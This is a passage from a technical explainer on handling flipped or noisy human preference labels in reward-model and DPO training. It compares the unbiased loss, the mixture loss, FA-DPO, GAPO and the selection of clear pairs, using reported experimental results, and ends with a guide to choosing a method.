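
None of these losses recovers the information lost to flipped labels. Chowdhury et al. show that training with the unbiased loss needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as training on clean labels, the same factor as in the earlier calculation for close pairs.

### How the unbiased loss performed

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their unbiased loss by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment model supplied the true preferences, and the researchers flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. When they trained reward models and then used reinforcement learning, reviews scored 0.78 on average with the uncorrected loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss, compared with 0.99 with clean labels. With DPO, the unbiased loss reached 0.99, while smoothing (0.83) did worse than no correction (0.88).

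These conditions were favourable because the flips were random, the researchers knew the flip rate, and they had removed pairs with nearly equal scores. The experiment also left out the mixture loss, although the paper derives it.

A second test used Anthropic's human labels without adding flips. The team tried assumed flip rates (ε) from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best results with 0.1. With Llama 2 7B, the unbiased version of DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for smoothing. This test is better evidence about real errors, but the team chose ε for the unbiased loss and used the same value for smoothing, which may have done better with a different one.

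### Estimating the flip rate from repeats

Hidden repeats provide an estimate of ε before training. Rearranging the earlier formula for repeat agreement gives

η = (2 × repeat agreement − 1) / (1 − δ),

where δ is the chance that a careful rater's second label is a fresh guess. If raters repeat 86% of their choices and δ = 0.1, then η = 0.72/0.9 = 0.8 and ε = 0.1.

With 1,000 repeats, the sampling error in ε is about ±0.024, but the uncertainty about δ is more serious. The same 86% implies ε = 0.14 if δ = 0. It implies ε = 0.05 if either δ = 0.2, or δ = 0.1 and raters lapse independently on the two showings.

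The 14% disagreement rate on repeats isn't a reliable estimate of the flip rate ε on its own, because some of those disagreements come from careful raters wavering on close pairs, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for. Golden questions give a useful second estimate because careful raters rarely waver on them. If raters get 95% of well-chosen golden questions right, ε is unlikely to be much above 0.05.

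The cost of a wrong estimate is lopsided. With plenty of labels, both the mixture loss and the unbiased loss fit a probability of

(observed share − assumed ε) / (1 − 2 × assumed ε).

Suppose the true flip rate is 0.1 and careful raters choose A 90% of the time, so that 82% of the labels favour A.

| Assumed ε | Fitted probability | Fitted log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.78 |
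| 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.14 | 0.94 | 2.83 |
| 0.18 or more | 1 | No finite value |

An estimate that is too low corrects only part of the shrinkage. One that is too high exaggerates clear preferences, and at 0.18 or above, the score difference on this pair keeps growing throughout training. A value near the bottom of the plausible range is safer.

The order of A and B is correct in every row. When labels flip at a constant rate, a correction helps mainly by restoring the sizes of the differences. This also removes the inconsistency in the earlier example with A, B and C, where no set of scores could fit the shrunken log odds.

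### A separate flip rate for each pair

Raters probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* presents FA-DPO, which uses the mixture loss but gives each pair its own flip rate. A small logistic model predicts the rate from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the language model, and the language model's implicit scores for them. Training alternates between this flip model and the language model.

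If the predicted flip rate is 0.5, the label has no effect on the loss. If the rate is above 0.5, the model trains on the opposite label. The paper proves that FA-DPO has the same solution as training on clean data if the flip rates are correct.

Flip rates are difficult to estimate because the labels show only the combined result of careful choices and flips. If 60% of labels on similar pairs favour one response, careful raters might favour it 60% of the time with no labels flipped, or 90% of the time with 37.5% of labels flipped. The proof that FA-DPO's flip model converges assumes that the language model already predicts careful choices correctly, which is what the training is supposed to achieve. In practice, FA-DPO depends on a warm-up phase that trains the flip model, using what the language model has learned early in training, before the alternating updates begin. In one test with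 20% flips, accuracy was 97–99% with the warm-up and 77–85% without it.

The main experiments trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, which was labeled by GPT-4, and on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with a very clear gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The table shows accuracy on unflipped test pairs.

| Data and flips | DPO | Smoothing | Unbiased loss | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
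| UltraFeedback, 0% | 68.2 | 67.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.6 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |
| HH_Golden, 0% | 98.9 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| HH_Golden, 20% | 83.5 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 98.1 |
| HH_Golden, 40% | 58.6 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 98.8 |

FA-DPO's accuracy hardly falls even with 40% of the labels flipped. No method could achieve this with random flips and limited data, but these flips followed a pattern. The researchers generated them with a logistic model based on the same kinds of features as FA-DPO's own flip model, and flipped every pair that it scored above 0.8. Every label in that group was therefore reversed, so FA-DPO could learn to recognise the group and reverse the labels back. To make the test harder, they let FA-DPO's flip model use only the lengths.

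The other methods apparently learned the false rule. DPO's accuracy on HH_Golden was 93.5, 83.5, 73.3 and 58.6% with 10, 20, 30 and 40% of labels flipped, respectively. These figures are close to the share of labels left intact, as expected if the model learned the reversed group as thoroughly as the rest. A method that assumes a single flip rate for all pairs can't correct this error.

Gains in the quality of the generated text were less consistent. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO's accuracy was 16.7 points above the next best method, but its win rate was only 2.6 points higher. Llama 3.1 8B gained 12 points on both measures. With no added flips, FA-DPO's win rate on UltraFeedback was about the same as ordinary DPO's.

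FA-DPO also can't represent a bias toward longer responses, one of the likeliest human errors. Its features describe the size of the gap in length but not which response is longer. If raters always pick the longer response, their label is wrong only when that response is worse. But a pair where the longer response is better can have the same features as a pair where it is worse, so FA-DPO has to give both the same flip rate.

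### Giving less weight to unstable pairs

*Learning Where It Matters* describes Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), which adjusts how much each comparison counts without estimating a flip rate. For each batch, it finds the small change to the model's weights that would most reduce the average margin. It then gives less weight to pairs whose margins would fall a lot under that change. The idea is that the margin on a wrongly labeled pair is often easy to reduce, because other examples contradict the label. The extra calculation roughly doubles the time per training step compared with SimPO, a similar method without this weighting.

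The DPO test with random and length-dependent flips described earlier also included GAPO and Dr.DPO, a DPO variant designed for noisy labels. The length-dependent flips train the model to prefer shorter responses. The table shows accuracy.

| Flips | DPO | Dr.DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 20% random | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| 40% random | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 |
| 10% length-dependent | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
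| 20% length-dependent | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 40% length-dependent | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

GAPO has the highest accuracy in every row except the last, where it ties with DPO. Its lead over DPO is 3.5 points on the original labels and 2.8 points with 40% random flips, so it is a better method overall in this test but shows little sign of extra resistance to random flips. The evidence of resistance is stronger for length-dependent flips, which at 10% lowered DPO's accuracy by 11.6 points and GAPO's by only 3.5.

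In a test with Mistral 7B, randomly flipping 20% of the labels reduced GAPO's lead over SimPO in length-controlled win rate from 3.6 to 2.7 points, but increased its lead in raw win rate from 3.9 to 5.3. Again, GAPO had most of its advantage without the flips.

GAPO's weights differ only slightly between correct and flipped labels. After one pass over data with 20% random flips, the average weight of flipped pairs was 16.9% lower than that of correct pairs, which reduces the effective flip rate from 20% to about 17%. Even among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, only 30% of the labels were wrong. The paper therefore warns against using the weights to classify labels as noise.

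### Training on clear pairs

A simpler approach is to leave out the pairs where raters are most likely to disagree. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a first reward model on all the data and measure the absolute difference between its scores for the two responses in each pair. They then train a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest differences. They reason that a single label approximates a choice probability well when that probability is near 1, but poorly when it is near one half.

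This experiment used Anthropic's human labels without flipping any of them. After the language models were trained with reinforcement learning, GPT-4 compared their responses with the chosen responses in the test data. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the models won.

| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 |
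| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 |

Each subset result is the best of six sizes, from 40% to 90% of the data, so chance inflates both columns. The selected pairs still beat the random ones by 6 to 9 points. The best size ranged from 40% to 60%. Lin's team suggests that cutting too much data makes a reward model learn an oversimplified version of human preferences.

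To check what the differences measure, the team had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences, GPT-4 matched the human label less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest, it matched 83% of the time. Lin and colleagues also tried keeping only the pairs with the smallest differences, and the resulting reward models did worse than guessing.

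Selecting pairs this way helps if errors cluster on close pairs. It does little about labels chosen at random, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. Because it ignores which response the rater chose, it also keeps the labels to which the first model assigns the lowest probability, and many of those are probably wrong. If the first model is biased towards long responses, its scores will differ widely whenever the lengths differ, and selection will concentrate that bias.

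*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) compared the Bradley–Terry objective with ordinary classification. The classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and its log odds are the score. An existing reward model supplied 40,000 labels, with errors more likely when the true scores were close. The researchers varied the overall error rate from 5% to 38%, then used each trained model to pick the best of 500 responses.

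Bradley–Terry did better than classification when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but its performance fell faster as the error rate rose. This is a little surprising, because the simulated errors followed the temperature model, under which Bradley–Terry remains correct, with smaller scores. The classifier probably did better with noisier labels because it is easier to fit with limited data. The scoring models were small networks or decision trees on top of fixed text representations, so the 10% threshold may not apply to a fully trained language model.

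The same study found that comparing responses to different prompts improved the reward models, especially when the responses to one prompt were very similar. Larger differences are easier to judge, at least for a simulated rater. It is less clear whether people can sensibly compare answers on unrelated topics, such as necklaces and tax.

### From artificial flips to human errors

Most of this evidence comes from labels that researchers flipped themselves. They therefore know which labels are wrong, but they can also choose a type of error that suits the method. Random flips suit the unbiased loss, and flips based on a few measured features suit FA-DPO.

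Human errors differ from random flips in two ways that affect the choice of loss. They are more common on close or difficult pairs, as the repeat tests suggest, and several raters can make the same error. The first difference can make a flip correction harmful. The skimming rater from the first section, with β = 0.69, picks the better response 96% of the time when a careful rater would do so 99% of the time. If a developer assumes a flip rate of 0.1, no rater should be able to pick the better response more than 90% of the time. The corrected probability is then (0.96 − 0.1)/0.8, which is more than 1, and the score difference grows without limit, whereas the ordinary loss would only have made it somewhat too small.

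The experiments on unaltered human labels are more relevant, but they used language models as judges, and a judge that shares the raters' bias towards length would reward a model for learning it. A more convincing test would train on ordinary crowdworkers' labels and measure accuracy on pairs that several careful raters had discussed and agreed on. It should include the mixture loss with a single flip rate, the simplest correction for labels chosen at random, which none of these experiments tested.

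### Choosing a method

| Kind of noise | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Coin flips at a rate measured with repeats and golden questions | Mixture loss, with ε near the bottom of the plausible range |
| Coin flips, with raters of known and differing attentiveness | Mixture loss with a separate η for each rater |
| Many random flips, and a model too small to memorise the labels | Unbiased loss with a cap on score differences |
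| A low flip rate that nobody has measured | Ordinary loss, with light smoothing if the scores become extreme |
| Skimming, with most errors on close pairs | Ordinary loss with more labels, or selection of clear pairs |
| A habit of favouring one slot | Ordinary loss with a fitted position effect |
| Errors that depend on a measured feature | FA-DPO or GAPO, checked on pairs that careful raters have judged again |
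| A shared bias, or an error that nobody noticed | New labels |

No loss function that uses only the labels can correct the errors in the last row, which raters share. Suppose careful raters would choose a short answer 60% of the time, but a common preference for length lowers its share to 40%. Correcting for a flip rate of 0.1 moves the share to 37.5%, even further from 60%. If raters split evenly because they all missed a dangerous error, the corrected share is 50% at every assumed flip rate. The developer needs judgments from people who have the time, knowledge or tools to see the difference. A few hundred such judgments on randomly drawn pairs would also show whether any of the other corrections had worked.
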